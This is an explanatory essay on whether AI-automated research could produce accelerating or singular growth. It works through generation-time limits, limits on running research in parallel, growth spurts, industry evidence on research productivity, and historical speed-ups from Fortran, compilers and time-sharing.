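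A singularity requires the generation times to have a finite total, however much each generation improves A. Generation times that shrink towards zero can still shrink too slowly for this. If generation n takes 1/n years, the total passes ten years at generation 12,367 and keeps growing without limit. There is then no singularity, even if every generation multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If generation n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is almost the same, the total for all generations is about 101 years. A singularity then follows even if generation n adds only 1/n to A.

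A falling doubling time is not enough either. In the six-month example, A rises from 42 to 1,806 in one generation, which is a doubling about every five weeks. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but each generation still takes six months. The 17-month calculation in the last section shortens the doubling times but leaves out generation times. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a full training run at a leading company takes months. For both to be true, a single generation would have to bring many doublings, or much of the improvement would have to come without a full training run.

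### Solomonoff's four years, with and without a floor

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that meets both of Ord's conditions. Suppose that AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster, and that they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

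2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed is infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed need not double with each generation for this to happen. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, the generations take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and the total grows without limit.

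Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months.

| Years from the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

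From the fourth doubling on, growth is exponential, at sixteenfold a year, because each generation improves speed by the same proportion. If each generation instead added the same absolute amount of speed, growth would eventually become linear. If the proportion kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential but would never become infinite.

Ord thinks generation times very likely have a floor of some kind. Some loops that improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Others take months, such as finding a better way of pretraining, or seconds, such as improving a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions). The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too. He therefore thinks progress could plausibly accelerate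 as machines replace people, settle into much faster exponential growth once generation times stop falling, and finally level off. This is a judgement about engineering. The theorem does not determine where the floor lies, and the three months in the example are only an illustration.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with the standard equation. They assume that research effort depends on an earlier level of A, because a lab needs time to deploy what it invents, while the difficulty of research depends on the current level. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, rules out a singularity, whatever the value of r. When r is above 1, growth still becomes faster than exponential. With a delay of three months and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof does not cover a system in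 which some improvements feed back into research instantly.

A delay slows progress long before the point where growth would become infinite. Suppose that λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, as in the last section, and that A has been doubling steadily every 4.5 months when AI takes over the research. Without a delay, the pace of progress reaches ten times today's after about 15 months. (The earlier figure of 17 months assumed that the first full doubling takes 4.5 months.) With a three-month delay, reaching that pace takes about three years, according to a numerical solution of the equation. The delay has less effect on the level of technology. A improves 360-fold in about 22 months instead of 15.

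Progress can still be fast in these models. In the table, computers with the floor are 512 times as fast after five years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, so ruling it out changes few people's forecasts. He also notes that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace, which he considers fast enough to be dangerous.

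Both of the theorem's conditions concern the whole future of the process, so no finite record can confirm or exclude a singularity without assumptions about what comes next. For example, an index of AI ability might grow by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the index would never become infinite, even though the standard equation would suggest an approaching singularity from the first three months of data.

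### How many researchers can work at once

In the standard equation, a lab can always speed up research by adding researchers. Even with λ at 0.5, a millionfold increase in effort makes discovery a thousand times faster, so enough researchers could finish any project in ten minutes.

Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. His example is a team trying to speed up production at a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

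AI research has the same problem. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier computations, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each one shorter. A lab also can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once. A project with 20 successive choices and ten options for each, for example, has 10²⁰ possible paths, far more than any lab could test. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they find.

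Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which means the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. It sets a ceiling on effective research effort. If P is that ceiling, and θ, λ and β are as in the last section, the growth equation becomes

growth rate of A = θ · (the smaller of E and P)^λ ÷ A^β

If a lab has 20 million automated researchers but can coordinate only 100,000 of them, doubling the number it can coordinate speeds up progress, but doubling the total does not. Better technology can raise this limit, which makes it less rigid than Ord's floor. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computing at once.

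Once AI takes over the research, the pace of progress depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, the standard result holds, and r above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate. If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than the difficulty of research, progress accelerates less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, automation may lead to faster exponential growth, but the growth rate does not keep rising.

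Suppose that effort has reached the ceiling and that a 1 per cent rise in A raises the ceiling by p per cent, where p is below 1. Acceleration then requires r to be above 1/p, so an r above 1 is still necessary but no longer sufficient. For example, p must be above 0.72 if r is 1.39, and r must be above 2 if p is 0.5.

Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, so past data may contain little evidence about the ceiling. He argues that it might be high for AI because copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. Switching from human to automated researchers could therefore raise the ceiling suddenly and by a large amount. But today's copies tend to think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than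 one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to make AI teams more diverse.

He concludes that parallelization limits may or may not delay an intelligence explosion, and that hardly anyone has studied how strong they are. One experiment he proposes is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would separate the limits of working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

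### Growth spurts

Some parts of the technology may also improve more slowly than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. In their simplest example, building a model takes two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two, overall efficiency is given by

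1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only A₂. The effect depends on how much of the computing the second process uses at the start.

| Improvement in A₂ | Overall gain if the second process uses half the computing | Overall gain if it uses 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times |

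The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-day cycle, with computing use in place of days. But here there is also a feedback loop, because AI's ability to improve A₂ depends on overall efficiency, A. When the second process uses 90 per cent of the computing, a 1 per cent gain in A₂ raises A by about 0.9 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement feeds back into better AI. After a hundredfold gain in A₂, the second process uses only about 8 per cent of the computing, and a 1 per cent gain raises A by about 0.08 per cent. The loop can therefore be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration at first, then become too weak for it as A₂ improves.

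Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. If people are still the ones improving A₁ when the spurt ends, overall growth settles at their pace. If AI learns to improve A₁ too, another spurt can begin. A lab in the middle of a spurt might struggle to tell how much of it is left.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that a lab can check using few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with those that take many resources to check, such as changing a model's basic design. They base this on first principles and say it would be useful to document which kinds of algorithm gain most.

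### Ways round the slow steps

These models assume that slow steps stay slow and that work has to wait for them. Labs have several ways to weaken both assumptions.

One option is for researchers to work on another idea while experiments run. In the ten-day cycle, a researcher spends five days working on each idea and five days waiting for its experiments, so overlapping the work lets her finish one idea every five days. With coding ten times faster, each idea takes 1.4 days of her time, and she can finish 3.6 times as many. The lab then needs enough chips to run 3.6 experiments at once instead of one. This helps when the ideas are independent. An idea that builds on the result of the last one still has to wait 6.4 days for it.

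AI agents can also prepare for results before they arrive. If an experiment has two likely outcomes, agents can write the code for both follow-ups while it runs. The lab could even start both follow-ups early and discard one. But the number of versions to run doubles with each experiment the lab looks ahead, so covering every outcome of ten successive experiments would mean running 1,024 versions of the next one.

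Quicker proxies, such as tests on smaller models, shorten the experiments. Suppose each idea starts with a one-day test, and one in five does well enough to need the full five-day experiment. With fast coding, the average cycle then falls from 6.4 days to 3.4: 0.4 days for coding, one for the small test, one for judgement and an average of one per idea for full experiments. That is nearly three times as fast as the original ten days. The gain shrinks the more often the small test rejects a good idea or passes a bad one.

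Better judgement about which experiments to run can reduce the number needed. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, and argues that better choices produce more progress per unit of experiment compute. It estimates that the value of this skill doubles for every 4.6 points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, had used about eight points per doubling under one forecaster's settings. Better choices alone made progress accelerate in 51 per cent of simulations with that figure, and in 88 per cent with 4.6.

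That is a large change from one parameter, so its assumptions matter. The estimate has to hold for models much more capable than those tested, and *TasteVal* also makes an assumption about the parts of research judgement it did not measure. Choosing experiments well also saves only those that a lab would otherwise have wasted. If one idea in ten works, perfect choice makes successes ten times as frequent, and further gains have to come from ideas that bring larger improvements.

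The most direct reply to Ord's argument is that a lab can improve an AI system without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and others argue that significant gains are possible without expensive retraining. A lab can give a model better tools or briefly train it further, and the improved system can return to research within days. Eth and Davidson also consider AI systems that make each new generation faster to train than the last. They do not claim this could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

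Quick updates could therefore greatly shorten the generation time, but how much they add to progress depends on whether their gains accumulate. Suppose a lab trains a new model every six months, and quick updates always double what the current model can do before their gains run out. The lab's AI is then twice as good at every stage, but it improves from one model to the next at the same rate as it would without the updates, unless the better AI also helps make the next model a larger improvement or finish it sooner.

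## Research productivity across industries

The models in the last two sections, which use Charles Jones's equation, need a value for β, the rate at which further gains get harder. Most of the evidence on β comes from industries where people do the research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in computer chips, farming, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. Almost everywhere, effort had risen steeply while growth had stayed level or fallen, so each unit of effort produced much less growth than before.

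### Turning money into researchers

Research productivity is hard to calculate because research effort is hard to measure. Headcounts leave out equipment, and dollars are misleading over long periods because the same scientist costs more as the economy gets richer. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. This measure also gives less weight to weaker researchers, if labs pay them less.

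Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates this measure of research effort with a hypothetical industry. In inflation-adjusted dollars, the industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes to salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years but spends four times as much on equipment in 2000. "Constant effort" in this sense therefore allows each scientist's equipment to improve as the economy grows, and research productivity fell even by this measure.

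### The chip industry

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues treat the growth rate of transistor counts as constant, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year.

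Chip density doubled about 21 and a half times in those 43 years, an increase of roughly three million times. Each doubling took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology, which is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.19.

With that value, Jones's equation also gives an estimate of what would have happened if the industry had kept its 1971 research effort.

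| Years after 1971 | Effort behind Moore's law (1971 = 1) | Density with that effort | Density if effort had stayed at 1 | Doubling time if effort had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 years |
| 10 | 2 | 32 | 14 | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1,024 | 81 | 4.7 years |
| 30 | 7.5 | 33,000 | 300 | 6 years |
| 43 | 18 | 3 million | 1,100 | 7.8 years |

Chips would still have improved more than a thousandfold, but each doubling would have taken longer than the last. The table smooths out the growth in research effort, and its figures are only as accurate as the equation used to calculate them.

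The estimated 18-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity depends on which spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the fall was 8-fold. A broader measure gave a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel gave a 347-fold fall, but Intel did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. In a draft from January 2017, the headline figure was more than 75. It is therefore much more certain that productivity fell than by how much. For the published version's industry-wide measures, β stays between about 0.14 and 0.22.

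Some of the money also went to goals other than density. Clancy reports an objection from Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume, that much chip research now aims to save energy, and that progress looks better when those gains are included.

### Farms, medicine and the whole economy

The table gives some of the other results from the 2017 working paper.

| Field and period | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
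|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1969–2009, seed research only | Growth in yield per acre | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | Growth in yield per acre | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Wheat, seed research only | Growth in yield per acre | 6.1-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | Growth in yield per acre | 1.7-fold | none (it rose) |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Drugs approved per year | 9-fold | 5-fold |
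| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved per clinical trial | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved per clinical trial | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth in productivity | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The estimated decline in research productivity also depends on how research effort is defined. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by counting publications, because spending by disease is hard to obtain. Productivity fell 4.8-fold when they counted only clinical trials, but 1.2-fold when they counted every publication. Research productivity also fell at more than 85 per cent of the publicly traded firms in their sample, by about 10 per cent a year on average.

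The last row of the table shows that research productivity has also fallen for the economy as a whole. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and more capital don't account for, fell by less than half while research effort rose 23-fold. Inventing new technologies, such as cars to replace horses, did not make up for the diminishing returns within each industry. But total factor productivity reflects much besides technology. Clancy cites work by the economist Dietrich Vollrath that attributes part of the slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving less often.

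Estimates of β are much higher for crops and the whole economy than for chips. Crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 4 to 6 per cent, which puts β at roughly 3 to 4. For the whole economy, β would be about 3 if productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year. β is lower for chips because they improved more than twenty times as fast as crop yields, while research productivity fell at a similar annual rate.

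### Harder in percentages or in absolute terms

Some critics accept these figures but dispute the word "harder". Clancy illustrates the disagreement with corn. Total US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Yields started at about 100 bushels, so annual growth slowed from 1.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Bloom and colleagues would count this as ideas getting harder to find. Others would say that nothing got harder, because the same effort produced the same gain every year.

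In Jones's equation, β is 1 when constant effort produces constant absolute gains. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more in absolute terms as the technology advances, even though the percentage gain shrinks. Chips are a clear case, since by 2014 the industry was adding about three million times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, with 18 times the effort. When β is above 1, research is getting harder whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. That fits corn if only seed research counts, because by that measure the yield gained per effective researcher fell more than twentyfold. It also fits medicine, where Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life instead of percentage growth.

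"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in percentages because growth theory is about exponential growth, and it acknowledges that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Clancy finds considerable agreement that it is. Studies of Chinese and German firms gave similar results to the study of American firms, and a study of many countries and industries from 1996 to 2015 found a general decline in research productivity, with some exceptions. Across the literature, constant percentage gains have nearly always required growing research effort, and several of the exceptions ended at least a decade ago.

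### Why each gain takes more effort

One explanation for falling research productivity is that researchers take the easy ideas first. If so, productivity should fall as a technology advances, not simply with time, and an industry that expands its research quickly should use up its easy ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest this may be why productivity fell so fast in chips. But new easy ideas can also appear. The years of life saved per cancer trial rose until the mid-1980s before falling, which would not happen with a fixed stock of ideas.

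In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that this explanation is too flexible, because economists can always make Jones's equation match the record by choosing a different β for each industry and period. They also know of no study that directly ties slower growth to the accumulation of knowledge. β ranges from 0.19 for chips to about 4 for crops, so a value from one industry is a poor guide to another, which gives the objection some support.

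Another explanation is that as a field advances, people have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. This is called the burden of knowledge. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and that research teams were growing. We would expect both if each person takes longer to reach the frontier and then covers less of it. Clancy reports related signs in science. The share of Nobel prizes for work published in the previous 20 years fell from nearly 90 per cent before the 1970s to about 50 per cent, and researchers increasingly cite older papers. These signs are ambiguous, because scientists would also cite older work if recent work were less useful.

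How much of β comes from this burden matters a good deal for AI, because copies of a trained model don't each have to learn the field again. If long training is a large part of why human research has slowed, past values of β overstate the difficulty AI systems would face in doing research. If research has slowed because easy ideas run out, replacing human researchers with AI makes less difference.

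Duplicated work, which lowers λ, explains much less. With λ at 0.5, 18 times the researchers would do about 4.2 times as much useful work, and chip research productivity would have fallen 4.2-fold instead of 18-fold. For duplication to explain the whole fall, λ would have to be zero, meaning the additional researchers contributed nothing. Bloom and colleagues also argue that duplication is worse when effort jumps within a year than when it grows over decades. They get broadly the same results with λ at 0.75.

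The quality of researchers could also matter. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu in which average productivity falls temporarily as more people move from production into research. Clancy lists institutional causes that other researchers have proposed, including companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and too much emphasis on citations. If these causes are important, better-run institutions could reverse part of the decline.

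### More patents for each research dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth. If growth slows for another reason, such as farmers not buying better seeds, they count that as a fall in research productivity. Fort and colleagues avoid this by using patents to count ideas directly. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records on nearly all private nonfarm employers from 1977 to 2021, and examined separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

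Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar rose over the period across all firms, but not among publicly traded ones. The magazine Asterisk, describing a 2025 version of the study, puts the rise for the average firm at about 50 per cent, with enough variation that the increase might not be real. Fort and colleagues also found a rise, relative to research spending, in breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, so a rise in trivial patents would not explain the result.

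Fort and colleagues also estimated that a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 per cent more by the 2010s. These estimates are correlations within firms, not experimental results, and the elasticities behind them (0.26 and 0.48) resemble λ more than β. Evidence closer to β comes from testing whether firms with the same research spending get fewer patents in later years, since those firms are working with a larger stock of existing knowledge. They found clear declines in only two of 18 versions of that test.

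Finally, Fort and colleagues compare growth in a firm's stock of patents with growth in its sales per worker. The link between the two stayed fairly steady over four decades, but the growth in sales per worker that patents do not account for declined, especially after 2002. They conclude that something else is holding firms back, possibly that less knowledge now spreads between firms.

Both teams may have counted correctly. Suppose a chip company's 100 researchers earn 10 patents in a year and make its chips 35 per cent denser. Decades later, its 1,800 researchers earn 180 patents in a year and again make its chips 35 per cent denser. Patents per researcher have not changed, but each patent now brings an eighteenth of the percentage improvement, so growth per researcher has fallen 18-fold.

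Each patent could add less even if the link between patents and growth holds steady, because Fort and colleagues measure the percentage growth of the patent stock. To expand its stock by 10 per cent, a firm with 1,000 patents needs 100 more, while a firm with 10,000 needs 1,000 more. Asterisk reports that the average patent's effect on its owner's share price fell over the period. It attributes the fall to markets no longer rewarding the best firms, but the fall would also be consistent with each patent bringing a smaller improvement.

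Fort and colleagues have good evidence against the idea that researchers now invent less, but weaker evidence against the claim that steady percentage growth needs more and more inventions. Their criticism of using growth to measure ideas is strongest for firms and the whole economy, where regulation, competition and demand also affect growth, and weakest for chips, because transistor density is a physical property of the product.

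### Higher returns that don't last as long

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) challenges the claim that research productivity is falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year. If it were, the paper argues, managers should have noticed and cut research spending, yet spending has kept growing. The paper tests this argument on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. It combines surveys of firms' research spending with more than 670,000 yearly records from individual factories to estimate how much more productive a factory is when its owner spends more on research.

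In the first period, up to 1991, a doubling of research spending was associated with about 0.7 per cent higher productivity the following year, compared with about 1.3 per cent after 2008. The trend was the same when the researchers used only the variation in spending that tax credits predicted, which they did in case successful firms simply spend more on research. Assuming that past research loses 15 per cent of its value each year, they calculated that the yearly return on an additional dollar of accumulated research rose from 8.8 per cent to 23.5 per cent.

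Such a large increase needs an explanation, because firms should keep expanding research until its return falls to its cost. That cost depends mainly on interest rates, the after-tax price of research and how quickly its results lose value. Interest rates fell and research became cheaper after tax, so Ando and colleagues infer that research now goes out of date faster. They tested this by measuring how firms respond to rivals' research, and the obsolescence rates they derived from those responses also rose sharply. One of their examples is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979 that faced more than 18 rivals and lost its lead to Lotus within a few years.

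Faster obsolescence can slow growth even as it raises the return on each dollar of research spending. If 15 per cent of a firm's useful knowledge goes out of date each year, spending $30 million a year on research can maintain a stock worth $200 million. At 30 per cent, the same spending maintains only $100 million. Ando and colleagues say in the abstract of a later version of their paper that obsolescence reduces the contribution of research to productivity growth in this way.

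The study also measures something different from Bloom and colleagues' work. Part of a firm's return comes from taking customers from rivals, which does less to advance the technology as a whole. The return also depends on the size of the market. Paying 18 times as much for the same percentage improvement can make sense if the product sells 18 times as much, so growing research budgets are not strong evidence that ideas are as easy to find as before. The study covers only manufacturing, and Ando and colleagues weighted the later samples to resemble the earlier ones, so the results may not apply to newer industries such as software.

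### What carries over to AI

The industrial record supports the claim that a fixed amount of research effort produces percentage growth that slows over time, so the boost from a one-off speed-up in AI research should fade. How quickly it fades depends on β, and the industrial estimates of β differ about twentyfold. A later section covers estimates for AI itself, which are more relevant.

The growth slowdown that Fort and colleagues describe has less bearing on AI progress. Goldschlag, a co-author of that study, and Ozimek warn that millions of AI researchers might not bring an economic boom if ideas spread too slowly between firms. That is a good reason for caution about the economy, but a company that finds a better way to train models can use it in its next model without waiting for customers or competitors to adopt it.

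This evidence doesn't show whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, because people supplied the research effort in these industries. Chips are a partial exception, since engineers use computers to design them, but people still did most of the work. Acceleration would depend on r, which can be well above 1 even where research productivity has fallen greatly.

For chips, with λ at 1 and β at 0.19, r is about 5. Suppose that each doubling of density had also doubled the research effort, as it would if the chips themselves did all the research. The doublings would then have sped up despite getting harder. If the first had taken two years, each later one would have taken 57 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many would have fitted into about 4.7 years. The total is four years in Solomonoff's example from the last section, where improvements never get harder. The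 fall in chip research productivity, which did much to persuade economists that ideas are getting harder to find, would therefore have delayed the singularity by about eight months. With a β of 3, as in the economy as a whole, the same loop would slow down.

No real chip industry could have followed that path, if only because new factories take years to build. The value of r also depends on the choice of measure. If engineers counted transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, measured growth would be half as fast, β would be about 0.39, and r would be about 2.6. The threshold of 1 therefore applies only if research effort rises in proportion to the chosen measure. Research effort does not rise in proportion to transistor density, and Chan and colleagues call the same assumption potentially questionable for AI.

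## Earlier tools that sped up programming and chip design

The last section covered industries where research got harder over decades. Computing has several examples of what happens when a new tool makes the research itself much faster. Since the 1950s, programmers and chip designers have gained tools that made some part of their work two, five or even ten times as fast. Each time, the whole cycle sped up by less than that, because another step then became the slow one.

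### Fortran

In the early 1950s, nearly all programmers wrote in machine language or assembly language, spelling out each operation of the processor. John Backus led the IBM team that set out to change this. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalled that programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Together, programming and debugging could account for three-quarters of the cost of running the machine.

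Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, let scientists write formulas in something close to ordinary algebra. A program called a compiler then translated their code into machine instructions. The Fortran team aimed to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer found and fixed one mistake, and estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. The team warned that a single case, which they had picked themselves, was seldom a good measure of the system.

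A customer's experience is better evidence. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, George Ryckman gave figures from General Motors' research laboratories, where he supervised computer operations when Fortran arrived. With Fortran, programming and coding took a tenth to a fifth of the effort required in assembly language, excluding the time spent formulating and analysing the problem. The total cost of a typical job, including computer time, fell by a factor of 2.5.

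These figures fit Amdahl's law. The total cost would fall by a factor of 2.5 if the work that Fortran reduced had made up between two-thirds and three-quarters of it, and nothing else got cheaper. Backus remembered a similar share. On the same assumptions, a compiler that eliminated coding entirely would have cut the total only three- to fourfold.

The compiler then became a slow step itself. At General Motors, a programmer who changed one line had to recompile the whole program, which usually cost too much once a program passed 300 or 400 statements. Fortran II let people compile a program in pieces, but Backus recalled that many users still saw compile time as its most obvious defect. The compiler spent much of that time making the program run fast, which was wasted effort when the programmer was only looking for mistakes. In 1954 his team had written that Fortran should "virtually eliminate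 coding and debugging", a prediction he later called hopelessly optimistic.

Programmers used much of the gain to attempt harder problems. Ryckman said the savings became less meaningful as programs grew too large and complex to compare directly with the old ones. Engineers outside the programming group also learned to program, and he estimated that the laboratories' computing workload grew at least three times as fast as it otherwise would have. His figures are good evidence of a large gain, but a laboratory can switch from assembly language to Fortran only once, and the figures cover too few years to show whether progress stayed faster.

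### Slow gains from better compilers

Compilers also kept improving after Fortran. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4 per cent a year. The estimate, known as Proebsting's law, was partly a joke about Moore's law, in which the doubling takes about 18 months. Proebsting assumed a fourfold gain over 36 years, and Scott (2001) points out in *On Proebsting's Law* that Proebsting chose those numbers to get a doubling time of 18 years.

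Scott tested the estimate by comparing standard benchmark programs with and without the compiler's optimisations. Optimisation made programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, these gains come to a little under 3 and 5 per cent a year respectively, while better hardware was adding about 60 per cent a year. Both compiler figures are rough. Even with optimisation off, a modern compiler does some things that the earliest ones did not, so the test may understate progress. For the scientific programs, Scott also used a different compiler for the unoptimised version, which could have made the gain look larger or smaller.

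*On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a later blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, compared the 2010 and 2020 versions of LLVM, a widely used compiler system, by compiling a graphics library with each. The code from the newer version mostly ran 10 to 20 per cent faster, but took about twice as long to compile. Ordinary code might have gained more, because the programmer who ran the test had already tuned this library carefully.

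A compiler that produces faster programs can lengthen the programming cycle if it takes longer to compile them, because the programmer has to wait for both the compiler and the program. Suppose compiling takes one minute and a test run takes two. If compiling time doubles and the program runs 15 per cent faster, the cycle lengthens from 3 minutes to about 3.7. With a ten-minute test run, the same changes shorten the cycle from 11 minutes to about 10.7.

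A compiler can also compile itself, which is a simple feedback loop. If a new version produces code that runs 15 per cent faster, it can make itself 15 per cent faster too. But compiling itself again produces the same program, so the loop ends after one round and the next improvement has to come from someone with a new idea.

### Waiting for the computer

Fortran made programs faster to write, but programmers still had to wait for the computer to run them. Under batch processing, they handed in a job, often on punched cards, and might get the result hours later. Time-sharing systems, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one computer from their own terminals and get replies in seconds. Critics thought these systems wasted computing power and would make programmers careless.

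*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) compared debugging at a terminal with submitting each run to staff and waiting two hours for the result. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote one program to solve algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze, then debugged one at a terminal and the other offline. The researchers put the advantage of working at the terminal at between 50 and 300 per cent, although it used more processor time.

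This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The debugging hours included the two-hour waits, when a programmer in an ordinary job might have done something else. Lampson (1967) criticised an earlier report of the experiment for not considering what its numbers meant. Differences between people were also much larger than the difference between the two ways of working. On the algebra problem, the slowest programmer took 28 times as long as the fastest. The terminals' advantage in hours was clearly significant only after the researchers adjusted for coding skill, though the terminals also did better in a second experiment with nine trainees.

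By about 1980, the wait was down to seconds, and IBM researchers asked whether shortening it further would help. *The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time* (Doherty and Thadhani, 1982) reports how many commands programmers completed at different response times. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if only the computer had got faster.

| Computer's response time | Person's time before the next command | Commands per hour | Commands per hour if the person had still taken 17 seconds |
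|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 17 seconds | 180 | 180 |
| 2 seconds | 15.3 seconds | 208 | 189 |
| 1 second | 13.3 seconds | 252 | 200 |
| 0.6 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 279 | 205 |
| 0.3 seconds | 9.4 seconds | 371 | 208 |

A simple use of Amdahl's law gives a gain of 16 per cent, but the measured gain was 106 per cent because people also worked faster. Doherty argued that people keep a short sequence of actions in mind, and that a delay makes them lose track and think it through again. If he was right, removing a wait can speed up the human steps around it, so calculations that treat each step separately can underestimate the gain from a faster cycle.

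People who enter more commands per hour might not finish more work, since they could be typing more and thinking less. Data from the US National Institutes of Health suggest that this doesn't fully explain the higher command rates on faster systems. Users there entered about 90 commands per session whether the system was fast or slow, but their sessions lengthened from 32 minutes to 48 when overloading raised the average response time to four seconds. That is nearly 11 seconds more per command, of which the computer's slower response explains at most four.

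IBM also tried fast response on a whole software project in Portsmouth, England. Managers had estimated 30.8 months of programmer time over 19 weeks. The project took 18.7 months of programmer time over 15 weeks, which was 39 per cent less labour but only 21 per cent less time than estimated. Testers found fewer than half as many faults, relative to the program's size, as in the team's previous project. But this was one project, its programmers had also received their own terminals, and IBM sold the computers that made fast response possible. The brief also contains at least one error in IBM's favour, giving the increase from 99 to 336 commands an hour as 339 per cent instead of 239 per cent.

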